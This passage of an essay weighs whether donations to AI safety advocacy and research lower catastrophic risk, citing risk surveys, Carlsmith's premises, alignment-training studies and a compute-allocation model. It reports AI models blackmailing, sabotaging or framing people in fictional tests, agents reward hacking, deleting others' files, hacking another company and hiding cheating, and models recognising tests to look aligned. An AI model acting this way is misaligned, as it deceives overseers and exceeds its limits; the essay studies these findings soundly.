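Groups that depend on donations worked on at least the first two. The Secure AI Project, which accepts gifts of any size, co-sponsored SB 53. In California, an outside sponsor usually helps draft a bill and organise support for it. The group also worked closely with Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, the legislators behind the RAISE Act. SB 53 followed an expensive failed attempt in California, SB 1047, which Encode had co-sponsored and the governor vetoed in 2024.

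It is much less clear how much credit these groups deserve for the result. Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California had taken up AI safety themselves, and the public favored regulation, with 97% of Americans supporting it in a Gallup poll that Moore cites. Legis1 reports that 38 states enacted AI laws of some kind in 2025. California and New York would probably have passed some law on AI anyway. The groups more likely helped by focusing the bills on catastrophic risk and keeping strong provisions in them, which could be worth a lot for the small sums involved.

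The laws also do less than the argument for advocacy requires. California and New York make companies publish a safety framework but largely let them choose which precautions it includes. Neither law would force a rival to use the hypothetical deception test. Illinois comes closer by requiring outside audits.

Congress could still override all three laws. It rejected proposals to do so twice in 2025. One was a moratorium on state AI laws, and Encode's lobbying on it was part of the $50,000 the group spent in one quarter. PauseAI US organised letters against the moratorium. Issue One's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes* credits civil society groups and key lawmakers with getting it removed from the bill. Issue One is a campaigning group and may overstate the influence of groups like it, but the defeat shows that the industry can lose to opponents who spend far less.

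The industry also wins policy fights. Late in 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to certain foreign countries. Nvidia lobbied against the act, having increased its lobbying spending by 388% to $1.6 million in the first half of the year. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the act from the final defence bill.

### Choosing a lobbyist from outside

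Lobbyists do much of their work in private and have good reasons not to publish it. Disclosure records show how much a group spent and which bills it discussed, but donors cannot tell from them whether the lobbying changed anyone's mind. Even Eevee, who favours (c)(4)s, found it hard to tell which were effective. Dickens prefers ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, partly because it writes openly about its work. However, ControlAI accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more.

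Small donors therefore tend to rely on advisers. In reply to Eevee, Zach Stein-Perlman recommended two groups, the AI Policy Network and the Secure AI Project. He also wrote that some donations to politicians and political action committees seem five times as effective as donations to the best 501(c)(4) organizations, and offered to advise US permanent residents who could give at least $20,000. He gave no calculation for the factor of five, so a donor who acts on it is trusting his judgement and has even less to check than someone who funds a research group with published papers.

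### Backlash and partisanship

A failed research project usually only wastes money, but a failed campaign can also turn a political party against AI safety or leave a bad law in force for decades. Suppose a law would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 microdooms. A $5 million campaign that made the law 1 percentage point more likely to pass would avert an expected 10 microdooms at $500,000 each, far below the $41 million per microdoom at which research matches a benchmark charity. But if the campaign were as likely to block the law as to get it passed, its expected benefit would be zero.

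This danger is greatest in elections. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the two biggest AI political action committees had put at least $44 million into 40 congressional candidates by the end of June. Leading the Future opposed Bores's run for Congress, while safety groups had spent nearly $470,000 to support him by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). If each side raises more because the other has, much of the extra money cancels out.

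Public First Action supports candidates from both parties through separate super PACs, which should make AI safety look less partisan. People who share its aims have still criticized it. A reader commenting on Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* accuses it of backing Trump-aligned Republicans who have no real commitment to AI safety, and of alienating potential allies on the left by spending in divisive primaries. The article itself criticizes the group for passing at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its super PACs while demanding transparency from AI companies.

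Advocates answer that AI is becoming a partisan issue anyway, and that staying out would leave the argument to the industry. This is a good reason for somebody to lobby, but a weaker reason to fund any particular group, since a clumsy group can do damage that the others then have to repair.

### Rules need methods to enforce them

Researchers can reply that a law works only as well as the tests used to enforce it. An auditor in Illinois will need a way to tell whether a model is dangerous, and an inspector enforcing a halt would have to recognise a forbidden training run. Dickens's ban would last until someone proves superintelligent AI safe, so it could end well only if researchers learned how to prove that.

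*Lobbying Report* (2026), a disclosure signed by Jeffrey Starr, shows that a group concerned with the danger of "uncontrolled superintelligence" lobbied Congress on federal funding for alignment research and for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. Winning such funding could pay for far more research than the lobbying cost, although the government might not choose the projects a donor would.

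The two kinds of work therefore depend on each other, and the next $10,000 is better spent on whichever is further behind. If good tests exist and companies refuse to run them, advocacy should come first. If Illinois's auditors still lack tests they can trust in 2028, another audit law will add little until researchers develop some.

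## How likely an AI catastrophe is

Surveys and forecasts mostly estimate the total chance of an AI catastrophe, but a donor needs to know how much of that risk research funded now could still prevent. Suppose the total is 10%. If two percentage points come from AI that arrives before the research can produce anything, and five come from dangers it doesn't address, the research could prevent only the remaining three.

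The second deduction can be large, because experts worry about many different things. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose their three main concerns for 2025–2030 from a list of 24 risks. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27%, followed by the centralisation of power at 24%. A project that stops AI systems from deceiving their operators might do little to reduce either risk.

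The total risk can also be higher while the part that research could remove is smaller. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely because the problem is nearly hopeless may expect research to reduce the risk less than someone who thinks it is 20% likely and that the outcome depends on a few more years of work.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who until recently worried more about climate change, agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety although he had not settled how large the risk is. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This argument only requires the total probability of extinction to be larger than 0.1%. It is harder to know whether mathematicians can lower it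 by that much.

### What AI researchers think

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the group's autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. The survey included several differently worded questions about the worst outcomes.

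| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI turns out extremely bad in the long run, for example through extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

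Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet respondents' median estimate for extinction from loss of control was twice as high. No respondent saw both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific danger probably raised the estimates.

Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was worded. The graduates gave much lower estimates when the question included the odds of other unlikely events. Wording may affect AI researchers less, since they are more used to numbers and those who had thought most about the risk gave higher estimates. But only 15% of the researchers invited to the survey took part, and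 knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that for the question in the second row, the median doubled to 10% and the mean rose to 18.3%. The doubling overstates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them answer 10% or more. The share who did was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% across all wordings in 2024.

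Both surveys are now out of date. The researchers in 2023 expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a solution to one of them less than three years later, in September 2026, which Live Science covers in *Why would you ruin your career?* Even on a 2025 panel described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving such a problem by 2040. The surveyed researchers expected to have much more time, though this doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction.

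A donor who trusts all the respondents equally should use the mean rather than the median, because the value of her gift rises in proportion to the risk. If nine people say 1% and one says 50%, the median is 1%, but the mean is about 6%. The disadvantage is that a few extreme answers can account for most of the mean.

### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament that brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions on many subjects. Participants earned rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The AI specialists' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians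 were 12% and 2.1%. Individual forecasts of extinction ranged from below one in a million to over a third.

The tournament's own results give a donor little reason to side with the superforecasters on the basis of their record. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* looks at 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. People who worry about AI can also forecast well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a group in which three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The group's median forecasts for AI's scores on research-related tests in 2025 were mostly right. Neither paper shows who is better at predicting something that has never happened.

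The institute now questions a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is based on a survey in May and June that asked the experts to consider two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the experts' median probability that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

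| Catastrophe happens by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A donor who thinks the two scenarios equally likely would put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 6%. That figure includes disasters that most of humanity would survive, so the risk of extinction is lower. In the rapid scenario, only about a tenth of the risk falls before 2030, which leaves time for research funded now to make a difference. But decisions made before 2030 could still determine much of what happens later.

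The superforecasters have moved towards the experts on how much AI will matter. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), between summer 2025 and spring 2026 the superforecasters' average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-level scale, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters also give a 70% chance, and the experts 62%, that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

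Researchers may also have become more cautious. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 38% said faster progress would. The questions differ, so this is only a rough sign of change.

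### How Carlsmith built his estimate

Most survey respondents give a number without showing how they reached it. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), breaks one route to catastrophe into six premises. He first gave these probabilities in 2021. Each one assumes that the premises above it are true, and the last column shows their running product.

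| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that never seeks power against its makers' wishes is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
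| Some of the AI in use seeks power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists examples of the tasks in the first premise: scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.

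In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. He could have reached about that figure without becoming much more pessimistic about AI's goals, because the total is already 9.9% if the first two premises are certain and the others are unchanged. Both premises look much more likely at the end of 2026 than they did in 2021, since companies are competing to sell AI agents and those agents can do advanced mathematics. For a donor who accepts Carlsmith's other numbers, the total should therefore be closer to 10% than to 5%.

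Reviewers of Carlsmith's report disagreed with him in both directions. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the probability of catastrophe at 77% or more. A product of six probabilities can be that high only if each is at least 77%, so Soares must disagree with Carlsmith about at least four premises. Thorstad put the probability at about one in five million. He thinks Carlsmith offers too little evidence that AI would seek power, let alone enough power to disempower everyone. A difference this large comes from what people believe about AI, though splitting a claim into steps can lower the estimate, as Soares's side has long complained.

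The 5% excludes harm from people who deliberately misuse AI, so the total risk from AI should be higher. Carlsmith does not address which measures would lower the risk, but his table shows where research might help. Research can do little about the first two premises, but if it lowered the probability of the third from 40% to 36%, the 5% estimate would fall by a tenth, to 4.5%.

### The evidence from 2026

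The most important new evidence is about how fast AI is improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that the models' scores on a set of tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in the research.

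The finding covers only well-specified tasks at one company, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish about the acceleration, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The finding is still evidence that the rapid scenario is more likely. The panel's median expert puts the risk five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one.

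Faster progress also leaves less time to remove the risk. If a dangerous system was ten years away at the old pace, it is five years away at twice the pace. A four-year research project would then leave companies one year to adopt its results instead of six. A donor who raises her estimate of the total risk because of METR's finding should therefore raise her estimate of the part that research can remove by less, unless AI speeds up safety research just as much.

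The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in summer 2026 to solve a problem. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires far greater damage, but the incident makes it harder to believe that AI agents will always stay within the limits people intend.

In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that he personally thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he also called the risk from existing models low. He is worried about future systems that improve themselves, and he says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His estimate is one person's opinion, and people who think AI may kill everyone are more likely to take jobs like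 his, so estimates from people in such jobs would be high even if the evidence were weak.

The reassurance about current models also deserves some doubt. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. METR criticised the report's overall argument and thought a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence. This does not show that the risk is high, but it is a reason for donors not to treat the company's estimate as a measurement.

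### The objection that nobody can know

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to Hubinger giving any number. Gold argues that the public takes "10%" from a senior scientist as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, adds that the danger is poorly defined. He argues that a proper risk analysis multiplies the probability of a specific hazard by exposure and vulnerability to it, and that "AI" is not a specific hazard. He also asks which outcomes could be as bad as extinction, and notes that the warnings come as AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public.

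Gold is right that Hubinger's 10% isn't based on earlier cases, as an epidemiologist's estimate would be. The surveys also support him, because their results changed with the wording of the questions. But his argument applies equally to 0.1%, and a donor who gives to malaria charities because she thinks the AI risk is negligible is also relying on a guess. Benthall's complaint is easier to act on, because a donor can check whether a figure covers extinction, disempowerment or the deaths of a tenth of humanity, and by what date, before she uses it.

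### How much the estimate matters

A total risk of 1% to 10% covers many considered views, though not the most extreme ones. If research removes the same share of the risk in both cases, a gift is ten times as valuable at 10% as at 1%. The share that research removes is much less certain than the total risk. This table shows what it costs to avert a microdoom under different assumptions.

| Share of the AI risk that $1 billion of research removes | Cost if the risk is 1% | Cost if the risk is 10% |
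|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | $10 million | $1 million |
| 1/1,000 | $100 million | $10 million |
| 1/10,000 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1/100,000 | $10 billion | $1 billion |

If we count only people alive now, research is as cost-effective as a benchmark charity when it costs about $41 million per microdoom. In the second row, research is the better choice if the risk is above about 2.4%. In the other rows, the better choice is the same whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

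Very low estimates like Thorstad's would change this only for a donor who is nearly certain of them. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the sceptics are right and the risk is practically zero, and a 10% chance that the risk is 10%, she should still use an estimate of 1%.

### What would narrow the disagreement

More discussion may not narrow the disagreement much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had little contact with the main ideas of AI safety, which suggests that some would change their minds if they knew the arguments. But people who know the arguments well also disagree. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and specialists discussed the risk at length. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and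 the sceptical group at 0.12%, and neither moved far. They then looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds, but expected one of the best to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

One reason is that both groups expect the next few years to look similar. If AI becomes dangerous only once it can outwit the people who check it, worried people would also expect it to behave well until then. To halve an estimate of 10%, a donor would need evidence that is about twice as likely if no catastrophe is coming as it is if one is coming. A few more years without a disaster are unlikely to provide evidence that strong.

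Some observations would be more useful. If AI starts making major advances in AI research without human help, and this speeds up progress again, sceptics who expect a slow transition should raise their estimates. If that speed-up fades in 2027 or 2028, worried people should lower theirs. Tests that give agents a real opportunity to gain access or resources against instructions, with no sign that anyone is watching, bear directly on Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. The answers to the tournament's remaining questions for 2030 will also show whether the people who forecast best over eight years tend to be the worried ones. The institute plans to make this comparison, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

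## Whether research lowers the risk

Research lowers the risk only if someone can solve the problem before dangerous AI arrives, the group doing the work makes progress that others would not have made, and AI developers use the result. A donor also has to subtract any harm the research does.

Suppose a method for detecting deception would remove a tenth of the AI risk if every developer used it. A nonprofit has a 20% chance of finding the method when nobody else would have, and a 50% chance that developers then adopt it. The project removes 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1% of the risk in expectation. If it also has a 5% chance of raising the risk by a tenth, the net benefit is half as large.

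### MIRI's "medium probability" of success

In 2013, LessWrong users argued about how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) could know that it had a medium probability of success. One supporter defended the estimate by saying that superintelligence would almost certainly transform the future and that hardly anyone else was working on it, so MIRI had a fair chance of influencing what happens. The supporter admitted that they could not break the estimate down into numbers.

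A sceptic replied that the conclusion doesn't follow, because a problem can be important and neglected even if the few people working on it have no effect on the outcome, or no effect they can control.

Another participant pointed out that the claim combines two estimates: the chance that humanity survives, and the chance that MIRI made the difference if it does. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving advanced AI, and MIRI would be the reason in one out of every ten cases where it survives. MIRI then adds five percentage points to the chance of survival. This participant thought that MIRI had lowered the risk by less than ten percentage points, but that a much smaller reduction would be enough to justify funding it. People have good reason to fund laboratories looking for a malaria vaccine, even though most of them will never invent one.

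The bar is much lower than a "medium probability". At $41 million per microdoom, a group that spends $10 million a year matches a benchmark charity if each year's work lowers the probability of catastrophe by about one in four million. A third participant would have been satisfied if MIRI had done no more than get better-placed people to start work a couple of years sooner.

MIRI announced in its 2020 strategy update that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. A donor who had given the programme a one-in-ten chance of success learns little from this, but it should make her suspicious of any group that rates its own chances much higher.

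### Whether there is time to solve it

The field has become more hopeful since then, though not everyone in it has. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough. Models learn a lot about human values from the text they train on, and AI has improved gradually, so researchers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky still fears there won't be enough time for this.

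In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. If he is right, donations are less valuable, because alignment research can remove at most eight percentage points of extinction risk, whereas on his earlier estimate it might have removed more than forty.

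Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, is less reassured, although he considers most current models pretty well aligned.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* describes a range of possibilities, from safety problems that are easy to solve to ones that are extremely difficult. Extra research matters most between these extremes, because companies would solve the easy problems through their ordinary work and donations could not solve hopeless ones. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30% chance of each extreme and a 40% chance of something in between, where a research programme would lower the risk by one percentage point. The programme's expected reduction in risk is then 0.4 percentage points. If she becomes more optimistic, this figure rises if she moves probability from the hopeless case to the middle, and falls if she moves it from the middle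 to the easy case.

### What alignment training has achieved

Some of the best evidence that people can make progress comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put Anthropic's models in fictional situations where an AI agent could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved. The sizes of these sets are in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

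| Extra training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging because the model learned from conversations in which a person had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, yet it behaved better when it had to act by itself. Most of the improvement came from the quality of the advice. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave), the rate rose to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65%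 to 19%.

Training on dilemmas similar to the test made models misbehave less in the test, but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating, and they still call aligning superintelligent AI an unsolved problem.

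Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and emphasised the ones that worked best, whereas Lindsey described what often happens. Together they suggest that researchers can find training that carries over to new situations, but can't yet rely on it.

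### Why some agents cheat much less than others

Efforts to reduce cheating on tasks, which researchers call reward hacking, also seem to work. The security startup Gray Swan tests how often agents fool the scoring system with a shortcut or do something off-limits to finish a job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

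| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Such wide gaps, even between models from one company, suggest that making agents capable doesn't inevitably make them cheat. But Gray Swan did not test what caused the gaps, and the models differ in more than their safety training. Customers also don't want agents that delete other people's files, so much of the improvement would probably have happened without donations.

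A low cheating rate, such as 0.8% of tasks, can still matter. Gray Swan regards cheating on unimportant tasks as a warning about more important ones, according to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). The results also depend on the test. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute caught all five leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and most of them would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

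### How much of this work donors pay for

None of these findings came from a nonprofit that depends on donations. Anthropic's staff wrote two of the reports, a startup that pays for its own public tests measured the cheating rates, and the British government funded the other tests. An outside group could have written a dataset of 3 million tokens, but only Anthropic could train its production models on it.

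Nonprofits contribute to research on how training produces bad behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a bad trait more common. It is joint work by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo (which started out on philanthropic grants) and Redwood Research (a nonprofit that accepts donations). The results could help companies remove the cause of bad behaviour instead of training it away afterwards, but joint authorship doesn't show that any company has changed how it trains its models.

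Donors might do more good by funding work that companies neglect. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, used to focus on fully understanding how they work but now gives more weight to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. So a donor who thinks researchers could still reach a full understanding will find fewer people working on it.

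But companies may have had good reasons to leave. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how tens of millions of dollars went into the field after a breakthrough in 2023, when researchers found combinations of artificial neurons that seemed to stand for particular concepts. By 2024–2025, different teams were getting different results from the same model, a combination that supposedly meant "God" turned out to respond to unrelated text, and attempts to detect lies generally did no better than simpler methods. Researchers have since become more hopeful, but a donor should ask a nonprofit that continues the older work what it knows that the companies don't.

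### Whether developers use the results

A company can quickly adopt what its own staff discover. Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. An outside group has to persuade people at the company who have other priorities and may not trust a method they didn't develop.

AI companies have adopted some ideas from outside research groups. METR, which takes donations and was then part of the Alignment Research Center, helped develop the idea that a company should commit in advance to stronger precautions once its models reach certain dangerous abilities. In 2023 Anthropic published such a policy and thanked the center. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar frameworks, and California now requires large developers to have one. Redwood Research developed ways to get useful work from an AI that might be trying to cause harm,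 such as having a weaker but more trustworthy model check its output. Google DeepMind included this approach, called AI control, in its 2025 safety plan for advanced AI.

A company can also reverse its decision. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list in which the critic Nathan Calvin objects that the third version of Anthropic's policy drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by citing costly steps the company has taken, including strictly filtering biological information and delaying a model. So METR's idea changed how companies describe and manage risk, but Anthropic did not keep the part that would have cost it most.

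Companies may also adopt a safety procedure without giving it much influence. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and said the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", as thezvi reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. If he is right, that supports the advocates' case for backing the research with a law.

Methods can also stop working as AI improves. Companies look for bad intentions partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey warns that this is becoming less reliable, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

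### Whether the research does harm

The most common worry is that safety research speeds up AI development. A model that follows instructions more reliably is easier to sell, and the income pays for more powerful models. Critics often point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers who cared about safety helped develop this method, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT.

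Speeding up AI development even slightly can cancel a research project's benefit. Suppose a project removes one thousandth of a 10% risk, which is 100 microdooms, and an extra year to prepare would lower the risk by one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms. The project then does more harm than good if it brings dangerous AI forward by more than about four days.

Defenders reply that companies would have developed anything so profitable themselves. This is plausible, but it would mean that the donation did much less good as well as less harm, since the companies would have made their models safer without it. A donor can avoid most of the problem by choosing work with little commercial value, such as tests for whether an AI would sabotage the people who supervise it.

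False reassurance may be harder to avoid. Kutasov and colleagues found that when a company trains a model on situations like those in a test, the score improves but the test becomes worse at revealing danger. Models can also recognise tests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a 2025 talk, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described a Claude Sonnet model that scored 0% for misalignment because it noticed it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers could partly deal with this by directly altering the model's internal activity, and a simple method worked better than complex ones.

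Tests can also understate how well models behave in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look good in tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing them.

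Researchers found all these problems by checking the tests, which is a good argument for funding more of that work. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that companies can't train on them. An outside group can add another safeguard by publishing results a company would rather not see, provided the group doesn't depend on that company for money or access.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

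In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to matter more than the money, and hoped to improve OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also disclosed that Karnofsky had close personal ties to people who worked at OpenAI.

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and released ChatGPT in 2022, which intensified competition between AI companies. Critics of Open Philanthropy's grant say that it helped to start this race and gave OpenAI an undeserved reputation for caution. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have grown anyway because much richer backers had pledged $1 billion. Much of that money never arrived, which weakens this defence. OpenAI later put its total donations at roughly $135 million, so Open Philanthropy provided more than a fifth.

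The influence did not last either. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Two years later the board, which included a former Open Philanthropy employee, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was back within five days. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have been less careful without the grant, so we can't tell from this case whether such partnerships are a mistake. But the case is a good reason for donors to subtract something for possible harm from a grant's expected benefit when the recipient builds the technology they are worried about. Most nonprofits that take small gifts do not build advanced AI. For them, the more likely danger is that a company uses their work to make its models more capable or to look safer than it is.

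### Gan's model of safety research

If safety research works, how much could a large increase in it lower the risk? Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that uses 50% of its computing power to develop stronger AI, 5% to do safety research and 45% to serve customers. Over 18 months, its AI progresses from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The danger grows as the AI becomes more capable, while safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. With these shares, the company in the model has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI.

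Gan then lets a regulator move computing power from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months. If the safety share is held constant, it can be as high as 14.8%. Doing more of the research early works better, because the knowledge then protects against more of the later danger. With this timing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%.

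In the model, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where H is the danger added up over the whole period. H is 1.39 when P is 75% and 0.71 when P is 51%, so the extra research removes about half of the danger. If the company starts with a 25% risk instead, the same policy lowers it to 14%, which again removes about half.

These results follow from assumptions. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. On that assumption, each month of research at the usual 5% share reduces all later danger by about 8%. The model therefore can't show that safety research works, only what would follow if it worked this well. Gan also assumes that the speed of learning, compared with its usual speed, is

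½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Half of the learning happens without any dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns as more is added. So raising the share of computing power dedicated to learning from 5% to 14.8% speeds up learning by only 36%.

Gan finds that a regulator would lose little by fixing the shares before knowing how productive safety research will be, unless the research also makes AI more capable. In that case, a rule requiring more safety research changes how fast AI advances, and so how large the rule's drawbacks are. The regulator would need to know the size of this effect to tell which rules have drawbacks it can accept.

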